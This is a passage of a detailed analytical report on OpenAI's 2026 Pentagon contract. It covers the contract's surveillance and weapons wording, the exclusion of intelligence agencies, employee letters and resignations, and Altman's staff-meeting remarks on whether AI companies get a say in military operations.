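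Such evasions have a precedent. In March 2013, Senator Wyden asked James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and then "Not wittingly". Documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked a few months later showed that the agency routinely collected such data.

The clause still has some force despite these words, though critics sometimes write as if it had none. An analyst who searches for an American by name is acting deliberately, however the data reached the database. The loophole is widest for searches that cover a large population for some other purpose.

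### "Tracking, surveillance, or monitoring"

OpenAI gave The Atlantic no definition of these or any other terms. This omission is serious because the government defines surveillance narrowly. For more than a decade, it has defended warrantless FISA programmes by arguing that only the initial targeting and collection count as surveillance. Laperruque explains that the government does not use the term when the FBI or the NSA later searches its databases for an American by name.

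Brad Carson, who was the Army's general counsel and later its under secretary, doubts that the Pentagon would apply the word "surveillance" to a language model that compiles dossiers on citizens from government and commercial databases. He also thinks its lawyers could argue that "tracking" and "monitoring" require observation over time, and so might permit a single query, such as who attended a certain mosque in Tulsa and also booked a trip to New York. Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded Public First, a political group that campaigns for AI safety regulation and is partly funded by Anthropic. But the government has used the narrow definition he describes.

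The best evidence against Carson's reading is that the amendment refers to the "procurement or use" of commercially acquired information. The word "use" suggests that searching the data counts as well as buying it. Laperruque found this encouraging, but he could not tell whether it would override the government's usual definition.

Carson also objected to the phrase "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit", which he considers weaker than saying plainly that the limitation prohibits something. The phrase might equally help OpenAI. If the Department signed the document, it will find it awkward to argue later for a different understanding.

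Brokers often sell phone records under a device number with no name attached, and experts told The Atlantic that the Pentagon might not consider much commercial data "personal or identifiable". The clause could still cover such records, because it says "identifiable", not "identified", and someone's nightly location usually gives away their address. The amendment does not mention information that anyone can collect for free, such as social media posts, although the word "including" suggests that purchased data is only one example.

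The clause protects "U.S. persons," a term that in surveillance statutes includes citizens and lawful permanent residents but not, for example, people living in the country on temporary work visas. OpenAI did not answer when The Atlantic asked whether the contract protects undocumented immigrants and other non-permanent residents.

### Three searches of the same phone records

Suppose the Pentagon has bought a month of phone-location records for an American city, with device numbers in place of names, and an analyst loads them into OpenAI's model.

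The analyst first asks the model to follow the phone of one American who has criticised the department. Under the February wording, the Pentagon could say that purchased records are not "private information" and that following one phone for one month is not "unconstrained". OpenAI could reply that the search lacks a foreign intelligence purpose, but that requirement also applies only to private information. The March wording is much stronger in this case because the analyst is deliberately tracking a U.S. person with commercially acquired data. The Pentagon could defend the search only by arguing that "consistent with applicable laws" exempts everything lawful.

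Next, the analyst asks for every phone that was near a particular protest. The February text would probably allow this, because a search for one place and one afternoon is clearly constrained. The March text could be read either way. Most people would call the search surveillance, and the analyst knows that nearly all the protesters are Americans. The Pentagon could answer that it wanted to assess threats to a nearby base, that the data had already been collected, and that one query is neither tracking nor monitoring. That answer would be much harder to defend if the analyst then asked where the phones' owners slept and which other protests they had attended.

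Finally, to find a foreign agent, the analyst has the model search the whole city's records for a phone that was present at several suspected meetings with a foreign intelligence officer. Both versions of the clause almost certainly permit this, because the search has a foreign intelligence purpose and its target is not a U.S. person. Yet the model has to examine the movements of everyone in the city, and it may return the phones of Americans who happened to be nearby. The government usually treats such people as incidental. If the analyst then investigated one of them by name, the search would look deliberate again, although Pentagon lawyers could call it a query of data that the department already held. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, argues that the NSA has worked this way for decades and that the words in OpenAI's contract probably do not mean what most people think they mean.

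The amendment thus gives substantial protection to an American whom the Pentagon singles out, but much less to a population whose records it searches for another reason. Anthropic's disputed phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data" was aimed at the second kind of search and, as Amodei described it, applied regardless of the analyst's intent.

### The case that it was a real gain

Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who had criticised the February contract, called the new language "a significant improvement over the previous language with respect to surveillance" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). Brown believed the update addressed the questions about legal surveillance, but added that people's safety should not depend on "trust in AI labs or intelligence agencies".

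The fullest defence was Barak (2026), *mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a personal essay that Barak said did not represent OpenAI. He thought the critics paid too much attention to "legalese". In his view, a shared understanding of what the models will and will not do is what matters about a contract, and he was glad that this understanding now explicitly excluded the analysis of commercial data on Americans. He also argued that OpenAI's technical safeguards need not be perfect, because anyone conducting mass surveillance would have to get around them many times undetected.

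One reader replied that he and his landlord had shared an understanding that the landlord would repair the dishwasher, and that he was glad to have a written lease when the landlord didn't. Another pointed out that surveillance queries might look like ordinary data analysis, unlike requests for help with a biological weapon. Barak accepted that the problem was not completely familiar. He thought the contract was unlikely ever to reach a court, but said a court case would at least expose what the government was doing.

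Vague wording harms OpenAI more than Barak acknowledges. The company says its remedy for a breach is to terminate the contract. If a court then sided with the Pentagon, OpenAI might owe heavy damages, so it would hesitate to act on a clause that it had only an even chance of enforcing. Outsiders also cannot tell whether an unpublished part of the contract weakens the new sentences. Mulligan had promised a "clear and more comprehensive explanation" of the terms, but on Tuesday 3 March she told a user on X that she was not "obligated to share contract language with you". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's national security division, told The Intercept that only releasing the contract would settle the matter. Some OpenAI employees wanted independent lawyers to read it.

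### The exclusion of intelligence agencies

OpenAI announced another concession on 2 March. It said the Pentagon had "affirmed" that OpenAI's services "will not be used by Department of War intelligence agencies like the NSA", and that any services to those agencies "would require a new agreement". The NSA (National Security Agency) is a Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications.

This promise does not appear in the two sentences of contract language that OpenAI published. Altman's version differed slightly: he said that serving the agencies would require "a follow-on modification to our contract", which may be easier than negotiating a new contract. Either way, the agencies are excluded only until OpenAI and the Pentagon agree to include them.

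Carson did not believe the exclusion was in the contract. He noted that it would keep OpenAI's tools away from agencies doing urgent work on the war with Iran. Rozenshtein told The Intercept that a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract, "not a tweet". Their suspicion is reasonable but unproven. The Pentagon has not publicly contradicted OpenAI's statement, and Barak described the exclusion as a fact.

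Its scope is also uncertain. Mulligan said it covered "Defense Intelligence Components" and named three: the NSA, the DIA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. Astral Codex Ten counts nine intelligence agencies in the department, six of which OpenAI has not publicly named. Intelligence officers also work in ordinary military commands and joint task forces. Laperruque asks whether they could use the system there, and whether an excluded agency could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a search on its behalf.

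The previous weekend, Mulligan had instead told Brown that the contract did not cover intelligence work under Title 50 of the US Code, which generally governs intelligence gathering and covert action. But the DIA does some of its work, including work with commercial data, under Title 10, which governs the armed forces. An exclusion based on Title 50 would therefore have left part of the agency free to use the models. Jain told Nolan that such a limit would narrow the uses of the system but "doesn't solve the problem". Excluding whole agencies, as OpenAI did on Monday, is clearer and stricter.

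Laperruque considers this exclusion meaningful, given the NSA's history and the intelligence agencies' large purchases of data. But other parts of the Pentagon also buy data. The prayer-app records went to Special Operations Command, which is not an intelligence agency. As OpenAI describes the agreement, the command could still use the models, and only the surveillance clause would limit what it did with the records.

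### US Cyber Command and the NSA

When OpenAI announced the exclusion, it was already working for US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare headquarters, which is closely tied to the NSA. In *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, Poulson reports a $3.5 million contract for "AI platform training" that was active on 2 March. That is about 75 per cent more than the $2 million the Pentagon had committed under OpenAI's better-known prototype agreement, and Poulson calls it the company's largest public payout from the federal government.

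The contract does not contradict OpenAI's statement, because Cyber Command carries out military operations under Title 10 and is not officially an intelligence agency. "AI platform training" also sounds like teaching staff rather than delivering a model to a classified network, although the public description is too short to be sure.

The boundary between Cyber Command and the NSA can be thin. General Paul Nakasone, who now sits on OpenAI's board, led both at the same time. If they share people and tasks, a rule that admits one and excludes the other depends on careful policing of accounts and requests. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had taken steps to avoid a conflict of interest over Nakasone, and the company did not reply.

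OpenAI might eventually want the NSA as a customer. Mulligan wrote on 3 March that she would like to work with the agency given "the right safeguards", without saying what those would be. Barak was glad to avoid the intelligence agencies for now because their work is the most sensitive and it may be harder there to tell proper uses from improper ones. He wrote that OpenAI's leaders had promised to announce any change publicly.

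They have announced no such agreement, but in August 2026 the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The agency has a key role in a voluntary government programme for testing models, but the deputy director did not say which companies take part. Testing a model for dangers is different from using it to analyse intelligence, so OpenAI could join the programme without breaking its promise.

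### No change to the weapons terms

The amendment did not change the contract's language on autonomous weapons, so the ban on that use still applies only where law or department policy requires human control. Bullock, who welcomed the surveillance wording, noted that the new text "does not address autonomous weapons concerns, nor does it claim to".

Barak's essay suggests why OpenAI's staff may have worried less about weapons than about surveillance. He argued that a large general-purpose model in a data centre is a very poor choice for steering a drone, partly because the connection can be jammed. He also thought governments have little reason to use an unreliable weapon, but any government may be tempted to spy on its citizens to stay in power.

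Barak wrote that the contract prohibits the use of OpenAI's models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. A reader could not find an unconditional ban in the published text and asked whether the company had added one. Barak replied that he was "not updating here beyond our blog post". He expected that the models might eventually help people select targets, but said that OpenAI should not allow this without very extensive testing.

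## Dissent and support among OpenAI's staff

### The letter "We Will Not Be Divided"

OpenAI's employees began to organise before the company reached its agreement with the Pentagon. On Thursday 26 February, the day Amodei published Anthropic's refusal, staff at OpenAI and Google were signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". The signatories asked the leaders of both companies to put aside their rivalry and "continue to refuse the Department of War's current demands" to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, the two uses Anthropic had ruled out.

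The signatories wrote that the Pentagon was asking OpenAI and Google to accept what Anthropic had refused, and hoping each would fear that the other was about to give in. They argued that this tactic could work only while employees at each company did not know where their counterparts stood, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the next day. Altman maintained that the contract kept both red lines, so he would deny that OpenAI had given in.

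The organisers did not work for OpenAI or Google and said they had no ties to any AI company, political party or advocacy group. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they said they had verified that every signatory was a current employee of one of the two companies. Signatories could hide their names from the public, and about half did. Anonymity may have encouraged people who feared for their jobs to sign, but it also prevents outsiders from checking about half of the list.

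### How many signed, and when

Axios reported that more than 40 people from OpenAI and more than 160 from Google had signed by 5:30 p.m. Pacific time that Thursday. *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance*, in The Decoder, gave another early count of nearly 50 and 175, respectively. On Friday, while the designation of Anthropic was still only a threat, Engadget counted more than 50 from OpenAI and almost 400 from Google.

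By 28 February the numbers were 573 for Google and 93 for OpenAI, according to Mr Branding's blog post *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). On 10 March, Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) put the total at nearly 900 without dividing it between the companies.

At least the first 50 or so OpenAI employees signed before the deal, so they cannot have been objecting to it. Another 40 or so signed between Friday's count and Saturday's. In those hours, Trump banned Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the designation and Altman announced the agreement, and any of these could have prompted someone to sign.

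Gizmodo's *OpenAI Leadership Defends Deal With Pentagon as Employees Wait in Limbo* reports that 96 OpenAI employees signed, all before the announcement. Unless a few people withdrew, that is hard to reconcile with a count of 93 the day after the announcement. More likely, 96 was the number when Gizmodo published, on or after Monday 2 March. If so, hardly anyone else at OpenAI signed over the weekend, when public anger was growing. By then a request to "continue to refuse" may have seemed out of date.

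OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March, according to Financial Times reporting relayed by Tetley (2026), so the 93 signatories were about 2 per cent of its staff. Google's signatories were about 0.3 per cent of the nearly 200,000 people who work for its parent company, Alphabet. OpenAI's staff were therefore roughly seven times as likely to sign, although this overstates the difference because many of Alphabet's employees have little to do with AI.

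The two per cent who signed were a small minority, but the letter is not evidence of what the other 98 per cent thought. One current employee told CNN anonymously that many colleagues "really respect" Anthropic for standing up to the Pentagon, which suggests that sympathy for Anthropic extended beyond the signatories.

### What the critics objected to

Kahn reported that Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on keeping powerful models aligned with human intentions, criticised the company on X for accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to make it look as if further restrictions applied. Gao wrote this before the 2 March amendment. His description still fits the weapons clause, which forbids only what law or policy already forbids. It fits the surveillance terms less well now that they mention purchased data.

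Other employees objected to how quickly the deal was made. The anonymous employee and many colleagues accepted that the company should support the government while the United States competes with China over AI. But they felt that OpenAI had rushed such an important contract, according to Gold in *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal*. This was the easiest criticism for Altman to accept, and by Saturday night he had conceded that the deal was rushed.

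The same employee complained about the deal's presentation: "how it was perceived, how it was communicated, and what the narrative has become". Altman had sent his memo about sharing Anthropic's red lines only a day before the deal. A better announcement could have addressed part of this complaint without changing the contract.

Some critics also objected to OpenAI benefiting from the government's punishment of a competitor. There is less evidence that employees shared this objection. *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal* (Oreskovic, 2026) attributes it to "some employees and observers" without naming any. Journalists, not staff, introduced the widely repeated description of OpenAI "swooping in". New contract wording could not answer this objection, because it concerned the deal's timing, not its terms.

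On Monday morning, before Altman announced the amendment, research scientist Aidan McLaughlin posted on X that he did not think the deal "was worth it". He later described the debate among colleagues as "overwhelming", but said he was "incredibly proud to work somewhere where people can speak their mind".

Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, wrote that she wanted "independent legal counsel" to analyse the amendment's new language, Gold reported. She then reposted legal analyses, some supporting OpenAI's claim that the text secured its red lines and others calling it "weasel language".

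Her request was modest and practical, since OpenAI's own lawyers had helped negotiate the text and staff had few other ways to judge it. But an outside lawyer who saw only the published sentences would have been in the same position as the experts already disagreeing about them in public. OpenAI would have had to show that lawyer the whole contract to settle the question, and it has not announced any such review.

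### The defenders

The Information reported that Altman, Katrina Mulligan and Boaz Barak tried to reassure worried colleagues by explaining the agreement in more detail. Kahn thought their question-and-answer session on X was also partly meant for employees.

Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the secretary of the Army, responded to employees who had focused on the contract's wording by saying that technical controls are "often more reliable than contract clauses".

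She also argued that the terms were appropriate for the Pentagon. If the contract had been with domestic law enforcement or the NSA, she wrote, OpenAI "would have required different contract provisions". But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, and OpenAI had not yet announced that the agreement excluded the agency.

Mulligan trusted the law more than most critics did. "U.S. law already constrains the worst outcomes," she wrote, although it does little about purchased data.

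Barak wrote that people were wrong to treat OpenAI's contract as the deal Anthropic had rejected, or as less protective than the one Anthropic already had. He considered it "quite likely" that OpenAI's contract gave more guarantees against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "than Anthropic ever had", according to a summary of Business Insider's *Here's what current and former OpenAI employees are saying*. He acknowledged not knowing all the details of Anthropic's terms.

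Emil Michael's complaint about Anthropic's 25 pages of restrictions weakens Barak's case on the contract wording. His case is stronger if "guarantees" includes technical safeguards, although Anthropic reportedly had similar ones.

On Tuesday 3 March, Gold reported, some employees complained that observers were making a hero of Anthropic after it had worked with the Pentagon and Palantir for years with little scrutiny. They had a point, given Claude's reported use in the Maduro raid. But Anthropic had never presented itself as opposed to military work, and its record there does not show which company's contract offers more protection.

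Most of the staff who spoke out, on either side, accepted that OpenAI could work with the military. They disagreed about the terms and how the company had agreed to them. New terms could therefore resolve some objections, as the amendment did with Noam Brown's concerns about surveillance.

### Support for Anthropic against the government

A separate open letter asked the Pentagon to withdraw Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk. Its signatories came from OpenAI, Slack, IBM, the investment firm Salesforce Ventures and other companies, MeriTalk reported. Many OpenAI employees signed it, including vice-presidents and department heads, according to Gizmodo.

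OpenAI agreed with the senior staff who signed this letter and had told the government so. Their signatures are therefore not evidence of a revolt among its managers, since a vice-president could sign the letter and fully support the contract. Kahn's article seems to merge the two letters into one that both backed Anthropic's refusal and opposed the designation. This makes opposition to OpenAI's own conduct look more widespread than the evidence shows.

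On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google sought to support Anthropic with an amicus brief, a document in which people who are not parties to a case offer the court information or arguments. They signed in a personal capacity and needed the court's permission to file the brief, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Jeff Dean, Google Chief Scientist, and other AI researchers at Google* (2026). Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and the best-known signatory, had received a letter in February from more than 100 Google AI employees who wanted the company to adopt Anthropic's red lines.

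In a brief that the advocacy group Protect Democracy filed for them, the signatories argued that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's scientific and industrial competitiveness. They also called the concerns behind Anthropic's red lines legitimate. In a passage published in Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026), they wrote that even today's best systems are not safe or reliable enough to pick and kill targets on their own, and should not be used for mass surveillance of Americans.

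One sentence in that passage made it easier for OpenAI's staff to sign. The researchers agreed that such guardrails "must be in place" but said there were "various ways to establish" them. An employee who preferred OpenAI's filters and cloud-only limit could endorse this as readily as one who wanted Anthropic's contractual bans. The brief therefore shows that staff at both companies opposed the government's treatment of Anthropic, but not what OpenAI's signatories thought of their own employer's deal.

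The executives were much less friendly. Nolan noted that Amodei had called some of Altman's public statements "straight up lies", and that Altman had replied by indirectly attacking companies that abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

| | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Letter against the designation | Court brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | In circulation by 26 February | After Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | 9 March |
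| Addressed to | Leaders of OpenAI and Google | The Pentagon | A federal court in San Francisco |
| What signatories wanted | A joint refusal to permit mass domestic surveillance and autonomous killing | Withdrawal of the designation | A ruling in Anthropic's favour |
| Signatories from OpenAI | 93 by 28 February | "Many", including vice-presidents | Some of a group of more than 30 |
| Conflict with OpenAI's position | Yes, if the agreement permits either use | None | None over the designation |

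### Caitlin Kalinowski's resignation

On 7 March, five days after the amendment, Caitlin Kalinowski announced that she had resigned. She had led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work since November 2024. Before that she had worked at Apple and then at Meta, where she led the development of augmented-reality glasses.

Kalinowski accepted that AI had "an important role in national security", but wrote that two limits, "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization", "deserved more deliberation than they got". She said her decision was "about principle, not people" and that she had deep respect for Altman.

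Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* quotes a later post in which Kalinowski said her issue was that "the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined" and called this "a governance concern first and foremost". OpenAI was still rewriting the surveillance terms three days after the announcement, which supports her account. Her complaint also explains why the amendment did not persuade her to stay, since better wording could not change how the company had made the decision.

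OpenAI replied that the agreement "creates a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). It said its red lines were "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons", acknowledged that people had strong views and promised to keep discussing the issues with employees and others. The reply addressed criticism of the limits more than criticism of the process, and it described the limits more broadly than the published contract does.

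### Other departures

It is less clear whether Max Schwarzer left because of the deal. Schwarzer, a vice-president of research who led post-training (the stage that shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training), announced on 3 March that he was leaving for Anthropic. The AI news article *VP of Research Max Schwarzer Departs for Anthropic Amidst Pentagon Contract Controversy* (2026) linked his move to the deal and described it as part of a "values-driven migration" from OpenAI, a phrase it credited to unnamed industry analysts. The article also reported that Schwarzer publicly gave a different reason, that he wanted to return to work as an individual contributor.

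The trade publication The Stack also paired his departure with the Pentagon controversy in its headline, *Research chief leaves OpenAI as Altman battles Pentagon fallout*. The timing and his choice of employer make a connection plausible. People who leave for a competitor often give a tactful reason, but a senior researcher might also spend weeks or months arranging such a move. A week later Nolan wrote that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy and named only Kalinowski. She is the only person who openly attributed her resignation to the deal.

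Seven months later, OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. On 9 October, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

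The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company told him he was dismissed for how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He said talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. In Chan's account, neither side connected the dismissals with the Pentagon agreement or with Wang's posts in March.

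### What staff won

The dissenting employees' clearest gain was the amendment, which came three days after the announcement. They were not the only source of pressure, since lawyers were also attacking the contract and customers were cancelling ChatGPT. Axios reported that the agreement had appeared to be at risk unless OpenAI and the Pentagon addressed the concerns about surveillance.

Staff also had bargaining power that outside critics lacked. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 people to about 8,000 by the end of 2026, Tetley reported, and it was competing with Anthropic and Google. A company hiring that quickly has reason to worry when its own researchers criticise it in public. Management admitted it had acted hastily and gave employees a fuller explanation, including at a staff meeting on 3 March.

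Despite the criticism, OpenAI kept the "all lawful purposes" standard, did not strengthen the weapons clause that Gao's criticism fits best, and did not publish the full contract. The second letter had asked the Pentagon to withdraw Anthropic's designation. The Pentagon did not, but Lin blocked the designation on 26 March.

Google's employees had won more in 2018, when they objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Their protest contributed to Google's decision not to renew the work, which Amazon and Microsoft then took over. The signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" organised across two companies to make such a substitution harder, but xAI had already agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks earlier that week.

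## The staff meeting of 3 March: who decides how the military uses AI

Altman took questions from staff at a company-wide meeting on Tuesday 3 March, the day after he announced the new surveillance wording. He told them OpenAI would have no say over individual military operations. "Maybe you think the Iran strike was good and the Venezuela invasion was bad," he said, but "you don't get to weigh in on that".

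### What Altman said, and how it became public

Reporters learned of the remarks from leaks. CNBC saw part of a transcript, while Bloomberg, ABC and CNN each relied on an unnamed source. Newser's *Altman to OpenAI Staff* (2026) shows that CNBC took the line about Iran and Venezuela from the transcript and the summary of what the Pentagon wanted from a source. Altman very probably said the line, because ABC's source gave the same words, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg and referred CNN to Altman's public statements.

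Bloomberg's source also quoted Altman as saying "You do not get to make operational decisions". The "you" probably meant the whole company, including Altman, because in Bloomberg's report, which NDTV ran as *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, he was explaining what the Pentagon had made clear to OpenAI. The headline of The Times of India's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman makes it clear to employees at Townhall* instead presented the remark as a message to the staff.

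Bloomberg's source said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's expertise on applying the technology but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea. According to CNBC's source, the Pentagon wanted OpenAI's advice on where its models would fit and would let the company build the safety stack it thought necessary, but Hegseth would make the operational decisions.

Technical advice and opinions about operations can be hard to separate. If an engineer warns that a model often misidentifies vehicles in satellite images, the warning is technical, but it is also a reason to call off a strike that depends on the model. OpenAI can raise broader concerns elsewhere. It said on 2 March that it would join a working group the department was planning with AI companies, cloud providers and the department's policy and operational staff.

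Altman told the meeting that rushing the deal had been a "mistake" and that governments should work with companies that enforce safety standards, Gold reported. He predicted that at least one other company, "which I assume will be xAI", would in effect tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want", according to Business Today. Both xAI and OpenAI had agreed to let the Pentagon use their AI for "all lawful purposes".

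Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* treated the remark as Altman's reason for staying involved, and reported critics' worry that competition could become a race to loosen ethical limits. His guess supports both views. If xAI would do anything, OpenAI could not prevent a harmful use by withdrawing or by staying and refusing, because the Pentagon could give the task to xAI in either case.

The meeting also caused confusion about a possible NATO contract. The Wall Street Journal quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI was looking at a contract to deploy on all of NATO's classified networks, and Gizmodo's *Altman Reportedly Tells Staff OpenAI Wants Another Classified Contract* repeated the claim. An OpenAI spokeswoman then told the Journal that Altman had misspoken and that the opportunity was for unclassified networks. A news report carried by GDN Online also cited a person familiar with the matter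 who described the networks as unclassified.

### The war with Iran

Altman's first example was the war with Iran, which was then in progress, and his second was the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. The United States and Israel had launched joint strikes on Iran on 28 February, hours after Altman announced the agreement. His question-and-answer session on X began hours after the strikes, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*.

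The military reportedly used Claude in the operation. WBUR (2026) noted that the Pentagon had declared Claude's maker, Anthropic, a threat to national security one day earlier. The Pentagon declined to discuss the reports with ABC, citing operational security. No account of the staff meeting describes OpenAI's models being used in the strikes, and the company could hardly have deployed them on a classified network overnight.

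### Category limits and operational vetoes

Coverage of the dispute often conflated two kinds of control a supplier might have over the military's use of its AI. A category limit lets the supplier rule out a type of use in advance, such as tracking Americans with purchased data. An operational veto lets it stop a particular raid or strike it disapproves of.

| | Category limit | Operational veto |
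|---|---|---|
| When the supplier decides | Before the customer uses the system | During planning or the operation itself |
| What the supplier must judge | Whether a type of use is acceptable | Whether this target, raid or war is acceptable |
| What a commander can do | Plan around the limit or use another tool | Little, if the objection comes late |
| Anthropic's stated position | Wanted two, even where the law permits the use | Did not want one |
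| OpenAI's stated position | Has three, though its contract mostly ties them to law and policy | Does not have one |
| The Pentagon's stated position | Would not accept limits beyond the law | Would not accept one |

Anthropic consistently said it wanted only to limit categories of use. Amodei wrote in his statement of 26 February that the company had never objected to particular military operations. On 5 March, he wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei* that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, later said under oath that the company had offered contract wording disclaiming "any right to control or veto" lawful operational decisions.

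The Pentagon described the same limits as a veto, and Hegseth used the phrase "veto power" when he announced the designation.

He was partly right. Any limit on a category of use restricts some operations. For example, a commander who wanted drones to pick their own targets could not have used Claude for it, however urgent the need. But the commander would have known this beforehand, and the limit would have applied regardless of Anthropic's opinion of the particular war.

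The distinction fails when a supplier grants exceptions to a ban case by case, because the supplier can then veto individual operations. Emil Michael says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them for an exception during a missile attack. Anthropic denies this.

### Whether Altman contradicted OpenAI's red lines

In his remark to staff, Altman said only that OpenAI has no veto over operational decisions. None of the company's three red lines forbids helping officers plan an air strike on Iran or a raid on Caracas, as long as people choose the targets. An employee could think both attacks were wrong even if neither crossed a red line.

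He had made the same distinction publicly three days earlier, when someone on X asked whether OpenAI would turn off the tool if the government broke the rules. Altman said it would, but not "because we disagree with a particular (legal military) decision", according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*.

People dispute whether the Venezuela raid was legal. In the notes to *Is Claude Out of the War Business?*, a podcast episode with Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, the answer is "Absolutely not". If that is right, a similar operation would fall outside "all lawful purposes", and using OpenAI's models for it would break the contract. Yet Altman chose this raid as an example of something OpenAI gets no say in. A company with no say in an operation has to accept the government's view that it is lawful. Altman seemed comfortable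 with that, writing "We trust their authority".

Refusals by the model, which Altman had said the government would not override, also blur the distinction. A refusal applies a general rule that OpenAI set earlier, but it stops a specific task that an officer is trying to do.

OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan wrote on LinkedIn that the contract let the company modify its models "at our discretion" if they failed to refuse what they should or posed "more operational risk than we expected". She thought this gave OpenAI far more influence than a fixed contract clause would. Altman had suggested that Anthropic "may have wanted more operational control than we did". But if Mulligan described the contract correctly, OpenAI kept more power to intervene after deployment than Anthropic would have gained from its two prohibitions.

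### Altman's case for elected government

Altman wrote on X that the unelected leaders of private companies should not have as much power as a democratically elected government, and that he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as though they had more. Kahn reported that Altman was surprised so many critics trusted technology executives over officials who, at least in theory, answer to Congress and the voters.

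He also asked for some sympathy for the Pentagon. He wrote that the AI industry tells the Pentagon that AI will be decisive in geopolitical conflict and that China is rushing ahead, and then says "we won't help you, and we think you are kind of evil".

Altman's argument is strong on the choice of wars. Voters can remove a president over the strikes on Iran, but not the head of OpenAI. A company that could withdraw an essential system from any operation it disliked would have a say in foreign policy that nobody had given it. Its employees would also disagree with one another, as suggested by his example of someone who supports one attack and opposes the other.

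The argument works less well against limits on whole categories of use, and Altman did not apply it consistently. He wrote that he would also be terrified if the government decided mass domestic surveillance was acceptable. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports his pledge that OpenAI would not conduct such surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". An unelected executive would then be using his own reading of the Constitution to refuse something elected officials had permitted. Altman and Amodei therefore agreed that a company may sometimes refuse a use the government considers lawful, but they differed over how to secure that refusal. Altman said he would rather rely on technical safeguards than documents if he could have only one.

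### How far the argument reaches

A company can refuse to sell on certain terms without governing anyone. Lin wrote in her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". OpenAI gives its own employees a similar freedom to refuse. Mulligan said on X that the company would not ask them to support the department's projects if they did not want to. She also valued the deal at "a few million $", against company revenue of more than $20 billion, so OpenAI could have afforded to turn it down.

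A supplier gains more power by refusing to sell when the customer has no alternative. The Pentagon had no alternative to Anthropic for its classified systems until xAI signed, and by the day of Anthropic's deadline it could turn to xAI or OpenAI.

The government can also punish a company for refusing. A user on X asked Altman whether he was worried that a later dispute over what was legal could lead the government to designate OpenAI, too, as a supply-chain risk. "Yes, I am," he replied, adding that OpenAI would fight it if it had to. Altman assumes in his argument that the danger comes from companies overpowering the government, but here he was worried about the government overpowering his company.

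"Elected government" also covers more than the Pentagon. The president appoints the secretary of defense, and Congress writes the statutes that determine which purposes are lawful. Not all of its members supported Hegseth. Senator Edward Markey told him in a letter of 27 February that "life-and-death decisions to use deadly force must remain in human hands" (Senator Markey's office, 2026). Amodei noted that members of both parties in Congress had opposed the government's purchases of Americans' data.

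A senator's letter shows that someone can oppose the Pentagon's terms and still support democracy, though it is not a law and does not entitle a company to overrule the president. Lin later found that the department had "flouted procedural safeguards required by Congress" when it designated Anthropic, so obeying the department is not always the same as respecting elected lawmakers.

Secrecy weakens the argument further, because voters can judge only what they learn about. The Pentagon would not say whether it had used Claude in Iran, and most of OpenAI's contract is unpublished. Congressional committees can examine some classified work on the public's behalf, but the companies cannot do this well. Anthropic told an appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI says it will have more visibility through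 its cleared staff and classifiers, but secrecy rules would prevent those staff from telling the public much.

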